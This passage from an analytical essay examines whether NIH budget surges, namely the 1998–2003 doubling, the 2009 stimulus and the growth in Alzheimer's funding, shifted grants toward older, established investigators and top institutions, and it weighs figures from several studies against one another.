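| Aged 41 to 55 | 39.9% | 60.4% |
| Over 55 | 9.7% | 22.7% |

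Grants shifted strongly towards older scientists, with those over 40 going from about half of the awards to 83%, but the jump from 22% to 77% is probably exaggerated. Together, the two sources imply unbelievable results for scientists aged 41 to 44. In 1980 they would have won nearly 28% of the awards, more than twice as many as everyone from 45 to 55. In the early 2000s they would have won only about 6%, although scientists typically won their first R01 at those ages.

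### A steady rise in older grant holders

Charette and colleagues took snapshots of grant holders at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute every four years from 1998 to 2014. They sorted investigators by age alone and called those aged 56 and over "established". This group's share of the institute's grant holders rose from about 20% in 1998 to 36% in 2014, or about one percentage point a year. The share rose at an almost constant rate through the doubling, the sharp fall in paylines by 2006, the 2009 stimulus and the flat budgets that followed. If the doubling had favoured older scientists, their share should have grown faster while it lasted. NIH as a whole showed a similar pattern, with the share reaching 34% in 2014.

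This is good evidence that the end of the surge made no difference, but weaker evidence about the beginning. Charette and colleagues write that the rise was under way before the doubling, but their data start in 1998, so the earlier pace has to come from other records. Scientists over 55 won 9.7% of R01-type awards in 1980, and in Stephan's slides they made up 17.9% of awardees when the doubling began, an increase of about half a point a year. By 2003 the figure was 22.7% in the National Research Council's report and 24.9% in Stephan's slides, an increase of between 1.0 and 1.4 points a year. The counts may not cover exactly the same grants, but if they are roughly comparable, the shift sped up at about the time the surge began and continued at that pace after it ended.

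During the doubling years, the youngest group's share of the money fell, while scientists aged 41 to 55 kept their share until 2006. The youngest group was aged 24 to 40. The oldest group, aged 56 and over, received the most money per person in every year of the study. From 1998 to 2002, however, most of the competing money for P01s, the largest grants, which fund several linked projects, went to scientists aged 41 to 55. By 2014, the oldest group received 70% of it. Many of the recipients in both periods may have been the same people, since someone who was 45 in 1998 was 61 in 2014. Charette and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on individuals.

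### Did established investigators collect more grants?

A surge can enlarge existing laboratories by giving their heads additional grants. Stephan's slides describe a rise in grants per person during the doubling. Charette and colleagues found that the average number of research project grants per holder stayed about the same within each age group from 1998 to 2014. Older groups averaged more grants per holder throughout.

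Both could be right, because the overall average rises if the oldest group becomes larger, even when each age group's average stays the same. This effect is small, though. If the oldest scientists hold half a grant more on average than the youngest, and five percentage points of the population move from the youngest group to the oldest, the overall average rises by only 0.025 grants.

The kind of grant probably matters more. Charette and colleagues averaged over 43 types of grant, including small ones that multiplied during the doubling. A first-time investigator with a single R21 pulls the average down, so the average could have stayed level even while some established investigators were adding R01s.

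NIH's tables show only a slight change in the number of awards per winner. People who won R01-equivalents in competition averaged 1.07 of them in 1998 and 1.08 in 2003, and the average for all research project grants rose from 1.07 to 1.10. But the tables count only awards won within a single year. A scientist who wins one R01 in 1999 and another in 2001 holds two grants but never appears with more than one, so the tables would miss most of this kind of accumulation. Charette and colleagues counted all the grants a person held, so their measure is better, at least for research project grants as a whole. It shows no sign that the doubling changed how many grants scientists of a given age held.

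### Success rates by age and by experience

Charette and colleagues found that award rates were roughly equal across ages, but newcomers were much less successful. According to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, about 21% of first-time applications for R01-equivalent grants succeeded in both 1998 and 2003, compared with 35% of those from previously funded scientists.

The two findings are compatible because newcomers are not always young. NIH figures in the National Research Council's report help to separate age from experience. New investigators who applied were 44 on average, and those who won grants were 43. Among previously funded scientists, applicants averaged 52 and winners 50. Applicants without a previous grant were apparently at a disadvantage, but youth did not seem to hurt people with similar experience, since winners in both groups were slightly younger than applicants.

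Part of that handicap exists because the figures for previously funded scientists include renewals, which succeed more often than new projects. In Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for 2006, 14.7% of first-time applications succeeded, compared with 23.6% of applications from previously funded scientists. Matthews and colleagues give 14.8% and 17.5% for the same year, but their second figure probably leaves out renewals. If so, the gap is about two-thirds smaller when both groups propose new projects.

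The doubling changed first-time and established applicants' chances of winning a grant very little. NIH puts the success rate for all R01-equivalent applications at 30 to 32% throughout the period. Freeman and Van Reenen's 2008 article gives a rate of about 25%, which may cover only new projects. Newcomers won more awards because they submitted more applications, 23% more in 2003 than in 1998. Applications from previously funded scientists rose 19% over the same period.

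Newcomers needed more attempts to win a grant, even while money was plentiful. The share of first-time winners who had succeeded with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 49% in 2003 and 28% in 2007. This continued an earlier trend. In a 1997 survey by the American Society for Cell Biology, 43% of scientists who had finished their doctorates in the 1980s had won funding from a major US funder at the first attempt, compared with 25% of those who had finished in the 1990s. The extra attempts took time, which probably helps explain why first-time winners were getting older.

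### An ageing workforce

Older scientists would have won a growing share of grants even from a neutral funder, because there were more of them. Inside Higher Ed describes a study by the economist Bruce Weinberg that attributes the ageing of the scientific workforce to demographics and the end of mandatory retirement at universities. The oldest US baby boomers, born in 1946, turned 56 in 2002. The group that Charette and colleagues call established was therefore likely to grow for years from about that time, whatever happened to NIH's budget. A temporary surge in funding would not explain why the rise continued at the same pace until 2014.

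Demography can't fully explain the ageing of NIH grant holders, because they aged faster than the wider workforce. Matthews and colleagues report that the average NIH principal investigator was 39 in 1980 and 51 in 2008. The average member of the US labour force was 41 in 2008, and the average science or engineering faculty member was 47 in 2006. The average age of grant holders also rose faster than that of first-time recipients, by 0.42 years per calendar year compared with 0.26. If later entry had been the only change, the two averages should have risen at about the same rate in the long run. Either scientists were keeping their grants until later in life, or newcomers were becoming a smaller share of grant holders. The fall in newcomers' share of awards after 1980 suggests that the second was at least partly true.

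Freeman and Van Reenen adjusted for the number of PhD bioscientists of each age and found that a young scientist's odds of having an NIH grant, relative to those of someone aged 45 or over, had fallen more than tenfold. Without the adjustment, their figures imply a 26-fold fall between 1980 and 2005, so the older workforce would explain some of the change but leave most of it unexplained. However, both numbers depend on the doubtful shares for scientists aged 45 and over. The adjustment also counts every young PhD as a possible grant holder, including postdocs, who rarely apply for R01s. Much of the fall may therefore come from the wait for a first faculty job, which had been growing since well before 1998.

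## Funding shares of the top investigators and institutions since 1985

Newcomers won about the same share of R01s in 2003 as in 1998, but that doesn't show how unequally NIH divided its money among everyone it funded. The best-funded 1% of investigators received a larger share of the money as the budget doubled. Their share rose again after a budget cut in 2013, so budget growth can't be the whole explanation. A small group of institutions already received most of the money long before the doubling, and its share has changed little since.

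### The best-funded 1% of investigators

Lauer and Roychowdhury, who both worked at NIH, found that the top 1% of principal investigators received 8% of research project grant money in 1998 and close to 10% in the years up to 2020. The extra two percentage points came to about $420 million in 2020, equivalent to 800 average grants.

That means 800 grants running at any one time, or about 200 new awards a year if grants last four years on average. By comparison, newcomers won 1,720 R01s in 2003. Divided equally among the 34,587 PIs outside the top 1%, the money would give each about $12,000, or 3% of their median funding. But $420 million may be too low. Lauer and Roychowdhury also give a more exact share for 2019, 10.8%, which would put the gain since 1998 closer to three percentage points and the sum near $600 million.

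Most of the long-run real growth in the budget paid for more PIs. *Gender, Racial, and Ethnic and Inequities in Receipt of Multiple National Institutes* (Nguyen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023), which used the same NIH database, found that inflation-adjusted spending on research project grants rose 88%, from $11.9 billion in 1991 to $22.4 billion in 2020. The number of PIs rose 86%, from 18,820 to 34,936, so average funding per PI barely changed, from about $0.63 million to $0.64 million. The top 1% gained share because funding per PI varied more widely around that average.

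Lauer and Roychowdhury's figures for 1995 and 2020 show how the top group changed. Some of the percentages below combine their categories.

| | Top 1%, 1995 | Top 1%, 2020 | Other PIs, 1995 | Other PIs, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of PIs | 192 | 349 | 19,029 | 34,587 |
| Median funding (2019 dollars) | $4.5 million | $4.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Held one grant | 24% | 20% | 78% | 67% |
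| Held three or more | 44% | 56% | 4% | 11% |
| Held four or more | 15% | 41% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Under 46 | 19% | 9% | 46% | 31% |
| Over 58 | 17% | 46% | 10% | 24% |

The typical member of the top 1% had only 7% more money in 2020 than in 1995. The minimum funding for the best-funded quarter of this group rose 14% over the same period, from $5.7 million to $6.5 million.

The top 1% also grew much older between 1995 and 2020, as did other PIs. In both years, scientists over 58 were nearly twice as common in the top group as among other PIs. But PIs under 46 became relatively rarer in the top group. They were a little under half as common there as among other PIs in 1995, and just over a quarter as common in 2020.

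Age explains little of the overall inequality in funding among principal investigators (PIs). Lauer and Roychowdhury used the Theil index and found that differences within each age group contributed more than differences between the groups' averages. The same was true for gender, race and type of degree. In 2020 the median PI over 58 had $0.5 million in funding and the median PI under 46 had $0.4 million.

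### Three or more grants at once

Nguyen and colleagues' count of scientists with several grants is the clearest support for the popular view of the NIH budget doubling. PIs who held at least three research project grants at once made up 3.7% of all PIs in 1991 and 11.3% in 2020, and their share of the money rose from 12.7% to 28.0%. The proportion of PIs with multiple grants began to rise in 1998 and again in 2015, both years in which the NIH budget rose substantially.

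These scientists' funding also fell from 3.4 times the average per PI in 1991 to 2.5 times in 2020. One reason may be the growth in small grants. Lauer, in *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021*, found that R21s and R03s grew from 5% of research projects in 1998 to nearly 16% in 2015. A scientist with one R01 and two small grants counts the same as one with three R01s. Some grants also have several PIs, and if each PI is credited with the grant, more people will be counted as having three grants.

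The ageing of the workforce explains only a small part of the rise in the share of PIs with three or more grants. Older scientists do tend to hold more grants. In 2020, 13% of PIs aged 46 and over had three or more, compared with 8% of those under 46. But if the age mix in 2020 had been the same as in 1995, and the rate within each age group had not changed, about 10.7% of PIs would have had three or more grants, instead of 11.5% (both figures leave out PIs of unknown age). The actual figure in 1995 was 4.3%.

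Charette and colleagues, by contrast, found no rise in the average number of grants per holder within age groups. But they averaged over large and small grants at a single institute, and their data end just before the second upturn. The NIH-wide count is better evidence on whether investigators accumulated grants, and it suggests that the doubling led some established investigators to do so.

### Larger projects

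The top share can also rise because the funder chooses more expensive projects. Lauer ranked individual grants instead of people and found that the most expensive 1% received 8% of the money in 1998 and 12% in 2017. The share of the top 10% changed little, so the growth was limited to a few hundred very large awards.

Many of these came from NIH's own calls for proposals on set topics. Solicited projects received 20% of research project money in 1998 and 50% in 2021. They cost more on average than projects that scientists propose unprompted, and they are more likely to be clinical trials. This may also be why half of the top 1% of PIs in 2020 had a medical degree, compared with a quarter of the others.

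Some of the money for large projects pays for laboratories other than the named PI's. Katz and Matter compared NIH's R-series grants, which mostly go to individual laboratories, with a wider set that includes research centres and projects across several institutions. In 2010, the top tenth of PIs received 40.0% of the money in the wider set, with a median of $1.45 million, but only 30.3% of the R-series money. The bottom 40% received 11.1% of the money in the wider set and 13.8% of the R-series money. About ten points of the top tenth's share in the wider set therefore depend on including large joint projects.

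Newcomers rarely lead such projects, so moving money into these projects benefits established investigators, even if no panel favours anyone and no scientist receives an extra grant.

### Booms, cuts and timing

The top investigators' share of funding rose during the doubling, but the following years don't fit a simple rule that surges concentrate money. The right-hand column below is based on Lauer and Roychowdhury's description.

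| Years | NIH budget | Inequality at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | Doubled | Rose |
| 2003–2006 | Fell in real terms | Continued to rise |
| 2006–2013 | Mostly flat, apart from the stimulus | Level |
| 2013–2017 | Cut in 2013, growing from 2015 | Rose fast |
| 2018–2020 | Growing | Fell, nearly to its 2013 level |

Inequality fell from 2018 to 2020, when it should have risen if budget growth were the main cause. If scarcity were the main cause, inequality should have risen between 2006 and 2013 and not during the doubling. Research Professional News' *Top researchers—often old, white and male—gain most from budget shifts* reports that Lauer's agency found funding became more concentrated when the budget changed rapidly, which would cover both booms and cuts. But there are only two such episodes, and in the later one growth followed the cut so closely that yearly totals can't separate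 their effects.

A grant won in 2003 would still have been paying out in 2006, so the doubling could have caused the rise in inequality that came just after it. The fall in success rates could also explain the rise, since scientists with several grants are more likely to survive a failed renewal. But that advantage should have kept concentrating money after 2006, and inequality stayed level for seven years.

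A change in NIH policy, as well as the budget, may have contributed to the fall after 2017. That year, NIH considered capping the grants one PI could hold, but dropped the idea and directed money to early-career investigators instead. The proportions of early-, mid- and late-career PIs, which had been changing, held steady from 2017 to 2020.

The top 1%'s share of funding seems to have started rising only with the doubling of NIH's budget, since it was 8.3% in 1995 and about 8% in 1998. On broader measures, however, Katz and Matter found that inequality among PIs had been rising since 1985. The top tenth had about 2 to 2.5 times as much money as the bottom 40% in the first ten years, and 3 to 3.5 times as much by the 2000s. Inequality rose faster at the National Cancer Institute than at some other NIH institutes, and barely changed at the National Eye Institute in 30 years. The institutes'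 budgets may have grown at different rates, but this variation suggests that what each institute chose to fund mattered as well as how fast its budget grew.

From 1995 to 2019, the top 1% of earners' share of US income rose by 31%, and the top 1% of PIs' share of research project money rose by 30%. Before publication, reviewers of Lauer and Roychowdhury's paper asked whether this similarity was a coincidence. It may well be, since two series that both rise over 24 years will often match by chance, and nobody has shown a mechanism connecting them.

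The two periods of rising inequality also differed in who lost share. During the doubling, investigators in the middle lost share while the bottom half gained. After 2013 the bottom half lost share, and inequality among PIs with small and medium amounts of funding rose, after falling during the doubling. The bottom half is not made up mainly of beginners, so its earlier gain does not mean that the doubling favoured newcomers. Two-thirds of all PIs had a single grant in 2020, and the median PI under 46 ranked only slightly below the middle.

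### How long investigators stay at the top

The top share could stay steady even if the people receiving it kept changing. To test this, Katz and Matter followed scientists for eight years from their first NIH funding and measured how long they stayed in their starting rank. Those who started in the top tenth spent 58% of the eight years there, compared with 27% in a simulation that handed out grants at random, using the real mix of grant sizes and lengths. Excluding the starting year, which always counts, the figures are about 52% and 17%. Scientists who started in the bottom 40% also stayed there longer than in the simulation, but the difference was much smaller.

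Persistence at the top is far greater than multi-year grants alone would produce. Scientists may stay there because of early money, greater ability or the type of research they do, since someone who runs clinical trials may need a large grant every time. The group is also unusual, because a scientist whose first NIH funding is already in the top tenth has probably come with a large project or an established career elsewhere. The eight-year periods began in every year from 1985 to 2008, so the overall average does not show whether the doubling made it harder to displace those at the top.

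### Institutions

Funding was already highly concentrated among leading institutions well before the surge. According to The Scientist's *NIH Extramural Funding*, ten institutions received 19% of NIH's external awards in 1987. The top 100 received a little more than three-quarters, and 1,436 others shared the rest. Nine of the top ten institutions in 1978 were still in the top ten in 1987.

In 2005, two years after the doubling, the top 100 organisations in Katz and Matter's data received 76.8% of research grant money. The two counts cover different grants and may define an institution differently, but their figures are close enough that a large shift is unlikely.

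Lauer and Roychowdhury's series suggests a similar pattern. About 1,100 organisations received research project grants in 2020. The top tenth have received about 70% of the money, and the bottom half well under 5%. Inequality among organisations was already very high and has changed little. It increased after the doubling, decreased in the late 2000s and has increased slightly since.

One of Katz and Matter's measures seems to contradict this because it is sensitive to small changes in the share of the smallest recipients. From 1985 to 1995, the top tenth of organisations had 50 to 60 times as much money as the bottom 40%, and in the 2000s they had more than 100 times as much. The bottom 40% received only 0.6% of the money in 2005. If the top tenth had held 77% throughout, a ratio of 55 would have given the bottom 40% about 1.4%. The ratio can therefore double when the bottom 40% lose less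 than one percentage point of the total, which adds almost nothing to the leading universities' share, though it may be a serious loss for a small college.

Katz and Matter put the share of funding held by the top tenth of organisations in 2010 at 78%, about eight points above Lauer and Roychowdhury's figure of roughly 70%. About half of the difference seems to arise because Katz and Matter include centre grants that Lauer and Roychowdhury leave out. When Katz and Matter count only R-series grants, the share drops to 73.8%. The remaining gap may partly reflect rounding, since the 70% is an approximate figure for a long period. Another possible reason is that Katz and Matter spread multi-year budgets over the life of each grant.

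Other differences in method probably have the opposite effect. Katz and Matter include stimulus grants, which made up a larger share of income for small recipients than for large ones. They also count Harvard Medical School separately from the rest of Harvard and from its affiliated hospitals, and they note that splitting institutions this way makes funding look less concentrated than it is.

Between 2005 and 2010, the top tenth's share of the wider set of grants rose from 76.8% to 78.1%, while its share of R-series grants fell from 74.1% to 73.8%. The small increase in concentration came through centres and other large projects rather than ordinary laboratory grants.

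### States and types of institution

Medical schools and, to a lesser extent, hospitals receive above-average funding. Lauer and Roychowdhury found that inequality among organisations came from differences both between types of organisation and within each type. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *25 medical schools that received the most NIH funding in 2025* that 145 medical schools shared $19.3 billion that year. By its figures, the 14 best-funded schools, about a tenth of them, received 40% of the money.

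On the Theil index, inequality between organisations in the same state contributed more to total funding inequality than differences between state averages did. A state's main research university may receive hundreds of times as much as a small college nearby, and moving money between states would not change that.

But the index compares organisations, not residents, so a populous state with a single well-funded university would count as above average even if it received little money per person. Caulder, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Geographic inequality in funding by National Institutes of Health* that unequal funding harms almost half of the states. Massachusetts receives more NIH money per resident than any other state, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NIH Chief Defends Funding Shift to States like Nebraska, Iowa*. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *NIH Grants Heavily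 Concentrated in Small Number of Congressional Districts* (2025) reports that 20 districts with less than 5% of the US population received more than half of 2024 grant dollars. These findings and the Theil result can all be true, because research money goes to research universities and hospitals, which cluster in a few cities.

NIH now treats geographic balance as one factor in its funding decisions, according to NIH's *You're Invited* (2026). Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, told members of Congress that about 20 institutions receive about a third of its external research money, as quoted in *Ensuring NIH funding reaches all regions of the United States* on 27unihted, a blog critical of his policies. His estimate is plausible, because the 20 best-funded medical schools received about $9.9 billion in 2025, or 28% of the $35.3 billion that NIH awarded in grants, and other departments at their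 universities also receive NIH funding. If the new policy sends money mainly to the leading university in each poorly funded state, it could narrow the gaps between states but leave most of the inequality within them.

### Figures since 2020

Lauer and Roychowdhury's series stops in 2020, and later figures measure other things. Mesa (2025), in *Establishing a baseline*, reports that NIH funding for neuroscience rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and went largely to private universities in coastal states. We would also need those universities' share in 2008 to know whether the growth concentrated the money.

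The number of NIH-funded investigators fell in fiscal 2025 for the first time in a decade, according to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that spending on research project grants still rose by 3%, but the number of competing awards fell by 20.5%, from 10,265 to 8,161. The average grant grew by 8.9%, to $675,426. NIH attributes these changes partly to forward funding, which means paying for several years of a grant at once.

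Forward funding, in which NIH pays a multi-year grant all at once, will make later top shares hard to compare with the old series. The holder of a four-year, $2 million grant paid this way appears to receive $2 million in the first year and nothing in the next three, although she spends the money at the same rate as if it were paid yearly. When NIH pays only some grants this way, the top share for a single year rises even if no laboratory has become larger. Spreading each payment over the years it covers, as Katz and Matter did, would avoid the problem.

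## Two later surges: the 2009 stimulus and Alzheimer's research

Two later surges were designed differently from the NIH doubling. In February 2009 Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a stimulus law usually called the Recovery Act, which gave NIH $10.4 billion to commit within two fiscal years. Funding for Alzheimer's research began to grow fast in about 2015 and kept growing for a decade. Most of the scientists who received NIH's stimulus money already had grants, partly because NIH used much of the money to enlarge existing grants. The Alzheimer's money attracted many people new to the field, but more than half of them were already established in another field.

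### How NIH awarded the stimulus money

About $8.6 billion of the $10.4 billion was for research, and the rest was for buildings, repairs and equipment. NIH's ordinary budget for 2009 was $30.5 billion. *National Institutes of Health* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes three ways NIH awarded the research money. The figures run to April 2010, when NIH had awarded about $7 billion, and the averages are calculated from them.

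| | Awards | Money | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier applications that NIH had not funded | 4,044 | $2.7 billion | $0.67 million |
| New applications to Recovery Act calls | 1,544 | $2.4 billion | $1.6 million |
| Additions to active grants | 8,564 | $1.9 billion | $0.22 million |

For the first group, NIH went back to applications that reviewers had rated well but that it couldn't afford. The three institutes GAO examined raised their paylines from the 12th, 15th and 16th percentiles to the 25th. NIH announced the plan on 3 April 2009, and the first projects could start on 1 May. Most applicants had asked for more than two years of funding, so NIH staff negotiated shorter versions of their projects without having panels score them again. Newcomers could benefit only if they had applied before anyone knew about the money.

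The second group included the Challenge Grants, which were open to new applications. Scientists submitted more than 20,000 applications for about 200 to 400 of these grants (Palakovich Carr, 2010, *Stimulating Science*), so the chance of success was 1 to 2%.

Only PIs who already had a grant could receive money from the third group, which made up 61% of the awards and 27% of the dollars. In the simplest case, an institute could approve a supplement without a new peer review, letting a laboratory hire another person or buy equipment within its existing project. This suited a law meant to preserve jobs quickly.

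NIH also encouraged its institutes to consider three things besides scientific merit and their usual priorities: whether a grant would create jobs, whether it could produce scientific progress within two years, and whether it would go to a state where applicants had seldom succeeded. The list did not include being a newcomer, but some money did go to beginners. One institute offered early-stage investigators longer awards, and NIH set aside about $100 million, or about 1% of its stimulus money, to help universities recruit up to 117 new faculty members.

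### How many principal investigators were new

Sorin and Hannum (2014), in *Which extramural scientists were funded by the US National Institutes of Health*, studied about 13,000 PIs to find out how many jobs the stimulus had created or saved. They classified PIs by past research funding and by whether their money in 2009 and 2010 came from the stimulus, the ordinary budget or both. This roughly separates new PIs, who had no earlier grant, from retained PIs, who had held one before but would have had none without the stimulus. The remaining PIs had other NIH funding anyway.

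About 3,000 of the 13,000 PIs, or 23%, were new or retained, and they received relatively small shares of the money. Newcomers must have numbered well below 3,000, because the retained PIs were established investigators whom the stimulus kept from dropping out. The other 10,000 PIs already had grants and received additional funding. This strongly supports the view that a surge enlarges existing laboratories.

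Sorin and Hannum also found that the stimulus was more efficient at creating PIs than the doubling had been. Its short grants may partly explain this. A funder that cuts four-year grants to two years can support twice as many people with the same money, but only for half as long. During the doubling, NIH had also used about half of the real growth in R01 funding to make grants larger.

The increase in PIs did not last. NIH officials had told GAO they feared a "cliff effect", a sharp fall in success rates from 2011, when the stimulus money would be gone and scientists with two-year grants would need new ones. Two institutes had also promised to continue some stimulus grants from their ordinary budgets, which would leave less money for new awards. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, expected many of the rejected Challenge Grant applications to return as R01 applications.

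Accepting stimulus money could also put newcomers at a disadvantage later. NIAMS's *ARRA and New Investigators* (2009), a notice from NIH's institute for arthritis, muscle and skin diseases, warned them that a two-year R01 or a Challenge Grant would end their status as new investigators. The institute typically funded new investigators beyond the payline it used for established ones, so newcomers who took stimulus money would have to compete for their next grant without that help, after only two years of work. The notice advised them to weigh the trade-off carefully, and some may have decided to wait for a regular grant.

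### Did NIH prefer experienced investigators?

Existing grant holders could receive most of the money without any favouritism. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, used the stimulus to look for favouritism directly. They reasoned that NIH funds the applications it likes best first, and that the stimulus let it fund others it had judged good enough but had passed over. If NIH preferred experienced investigators, they should be more common among the regular projects than among those funded only because of the stimulus.

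Park and colleagues' sample contained 9,866 regular projects and 2,790 stimulus projects from fiscal 2009 and 2010. All the stimulus projects came from earlier applications, and the regular projects fell under the same funding announcements. The researchers left out renewals, additions to active grants and applications written specially for the Recovery Act. They called a project experienced if at least one of its principal investigators had received an NIH grant in records going back to 1985.

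By this definition, 76% of the stimulus projects and 75% of the regular projects went to experienced investigators. But R01s made up only 37% of the stimulus projects, compared with 62% of the regular ones. Most of the other stimulus projects were small R03 and R21 grants, which are easier for beginners to win, so we would expect more newcomers in the stimulus group even if NIH had no preference for them.

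To allow for this, Park and colleagues compared projects of the same grant type, funding announcement, institute, type of university department and year, and adjusted for cost and team size. Experienced projects were 4.5 percentage points more likely than others to come from the stimulus. Since about a fifth of the projects in this analysis were stimulus projects, the chance was roughly 22% for experienced projects and 17% for the rest. The difference was 6.6 points among R01s and zero among R03s and R21s. The number of grants that a PI's institution had received in the previous five years made no difference.

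Experienced investigators were more common among the projects that NIH had first passed over, which is the opposite of what we would expect if NIH favoured them. Park and colleagues conclude that their results "contrast starkly" with the criticism that NIH favours experienced investigators without good reason.

They also used each project's papers to check whether NIH had funded the better projects first. On average, a stimulus project's most-cited paper had 9.9% fewer citations than a regular project's, or 13.8% fewer per dollar. Stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% of the sample. Their shorter grants and later start may explain some of this, but the citation gap was at least as large among projects that started in the same five months. Experienced PIs did not produce more papers or better-cited ones than other PIs with similar projects,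 so favouring them would have been hard to justify.

Park and colleagues' regression doesn't support their further suggestion that PIs with no recent grants may do especially well. It adjusts separately for the amount of recent funding, so it compares these PIs with hypothetical ones whose recent grants came to almost nothing. If we instead compare them with PIs who had the average funding among recent grant holders, the two groups' papers are cited about equally often.

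### Other explanations for the difference

Park and colleagues concede that NIH may have favoured experienced investigators more than usual when it spent the stimulus money. They think this unlikely, because NIH knew the money was temporary and could have used it to improve its reputation by funding newcomers. This argument is weak because NIH had asked its institutes to look for projects that would create jobs and make progress within two years, and a laboratory that already has staff and equipment is better placed to do both.

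The way grants were funded may also explain the difference. NIAMS planned to use stimulus money for applications just beyond its payline, but to try to give newcomers in that range ordinary grants of four to five years from its regular budget. If it did, the newcomers' projects would appear among the regular projects in Park and colleagues' data, although they had scored no better than the stimulus projects.

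Even a few such cases could produce a gap about the size that Park and colleagues found. Suppose an institute funds 300 applications from experienced investigators and 100 from newcomers, and a quarter of each group lies beyond the old payline. If it used stimulus money for all of these, 25% of each group would have stimulus grants. If it instead paid for five of the 25 newcomers from its regular budget, only 20% of newcomers would have stimulus grants, a gap of five percentage points. We don't know how many institutes followed this practice.

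If this is the explanation, Park and colleagues are right that NIH did not favour experienced investigators at the final stage of selection. But their result would come from a policy of helping newcomers, and the review panels might still prefer familiar names. In 2003 and 2004, established investigators with new projects received better scores than newcomers. An institute that funds newcomers beyond its payline offsets such a gap, whatever its cause. Comparing funded projects shows only the combined effect of the scores and the policy. Park and colleagues did not have the rejected applications or their scores, which would help to separate the two effects.

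### Why the two studies do not conflict

Sorin and Hannum asked who received stimulus money, while Park and colleagues asked whether NIH preferred experienced investigators among applications it considered worth funding. Their answers are compatible. Even in Park and colleagues' data, about three-quarters of the projects had an experienced PI, whether the money came from the stimulus or the regular budget. So when NIH simply extended its payline, it divided the extra money between experienced investigators and newcomers in much the same way as its ordinary money.

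The additions to active grants then increased the established investigators' share. If newcomers led 24% of the 5,588 other stimulus awards, the same share as in Park and colleagues' sample, they won about 1,340 and would be only about one in ten of the 13,000 PIs who received stimulus money. This estimate is uncertain because GAO's count stops in April 2010 and Park and colleagues excluded renewals, which newcomers can't win. Still, it suggests that newcomers' share of recipients depended heavily on NIH's decision to add to so many existing grants.

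The stimulus is also a partial test of whether established laboratories gain from being ready when money arrives. NIH made its announcement about six weeks after the new law, and projects started soon afterwards. The proportion of experienced investigators among the earlier applications was still nearly the same as usual, but the newcomers in that group had already written their proposals, so the short timetable didn't put them at a disadvantage. The Challenge Grants, which required new proposals, would be a better test if we knew how many newcomers applied and won.

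### A target for new investigators

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science outside medicine, received $3.0 billion from the same law. Unlike NIH, it set a numerical target for newcomers. It planned to support 6,400 investigators on competitive research grants, including 2,400 new ones, about 20% more than it had supported in 2008. By the end of September 2009 it had supported 6,762, of whom 2,352 were new, according to NSF's *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*, a chapter of its budget request for 2011. The number of newcomers was just short of the target, and their share was 35% instead of the planned 37.5%.

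This looks much better than NIH's result, but the two agencies counted different people. NSF counted people as new if they had never been a PI or co-PI on one of its awards, ignoring fellowships, dissertation awards and small grants for planning or meetings. A biologist with 20 years of NIH funding but no previous NSF award would therefore count as new. NSF's total also included co-PIs and covered only competitive grants, whereas Sorin and Hannum's 13,000 PIs included those who received additions to existing grants.

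Success rates avoid some of these problems because they compare NSF's applicants with one another.

| | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from new PIs | 23% | 29% |
| All proposals | 25% | 32% |

New PIs' success rate was about nine-tenths of the overall rate in both years. They therefore gained from the stimulus mainly because NSF funded more proposals, and there is no sign in the figures that NSF favored them more than before. The benefit was still large, since NSF estimated that their success rate would have fallen to about 19% without the stimulus.

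Like NIH, NSF gave much of its stimulus money to proposals it already had, including some it had turned down, which received 7% of its stimulus awards. But it planned differently from NIH for the end of the surge. About 40% of NSF awards normally last three years, so a large group of scientists would have needed new funding in 2012. To spread out this demand, NSF made more four- and five-year awards, and the average stimulus award lasted 2.9 years, compared with 2.5 or 2.6 years for ordinary ones. It also used its regular budget to pay for more grants in full at the start, which left more of its later budgets for new awards.

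So a newcomer to NSF often had more time to produce results before applying again than one with a two-year NIH grant. NSF's 2009 figures cover only newcomers' entry, so they don't show whether more of NSF's newcomers still had funding five years later.

### New to the field or new to research

Alzheimer's funding grew slowly at first. Yearly increases of $25 million to $100 million between 2012 and 2015 raised the total by about 25%, according to Alzforum's *Proposed 2016 Budget Boosts Alzheimer's Funding By 60 Percent*. Much larger increases followed. By April 2019, NIH had received more than $1 billion in additional funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias since 2014, according to *Testimony before the Senate Special Committee on Aging* by Richard Hodes, director of the National Institute on Aging (NIA) (Hodes, 2019). NIH funding for this research now exceeds $3.8 billion a year, and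 *The Alzheimer's Association TrialMatch* reports that federal funding has grown more than sevenfold over the past decade.

NIA prepared for the first large increase by publishing ten calls for proposals on topics from molecular mechanisms to caregiving. COSSA's *NIA Releases 10 Funding Opportunity Announcements Focused on Alzheimer’s Disease Research* reports that the institute set aside money for these calls from 2016 to 2019. Scientists therefore had several years to develop an idea and apply, rather than the few months the Recovery Act allowed.

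From fiscal 2015 to 2018, NIA made 860 awards to 695 scientists who held R01s for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias. Of these scientists, 29% were new or early-stage investigators, and 38% were new to the field. Among those new to the field, 59% were established investigators who already had NIH funding in another discipline.

These percentages are easy to confuse. A neurologist who has worked on Alzheimer's since graduate school and wins her first R01 is new to independent research but not to the field. An immunologist with three earlier grants who starts to study inflammation in dementia is already an independent researcher, but is new to the field. If we assume everyone who was not established was new or early-stage, the published percentages divide the 695 scientists as follows.

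| | Established investigators | New or early-stage investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the field | 49% | 13% |
| New to the field | 22% | 16% |

Of the recipients, 29% were new to independent research, 38% were new to the field, and 51% were new to at least one of the two, so the share of newcomers depends on the definition. Only 16% were new to both. Established Alzheimer's researchers were the largest group, at nearly half.

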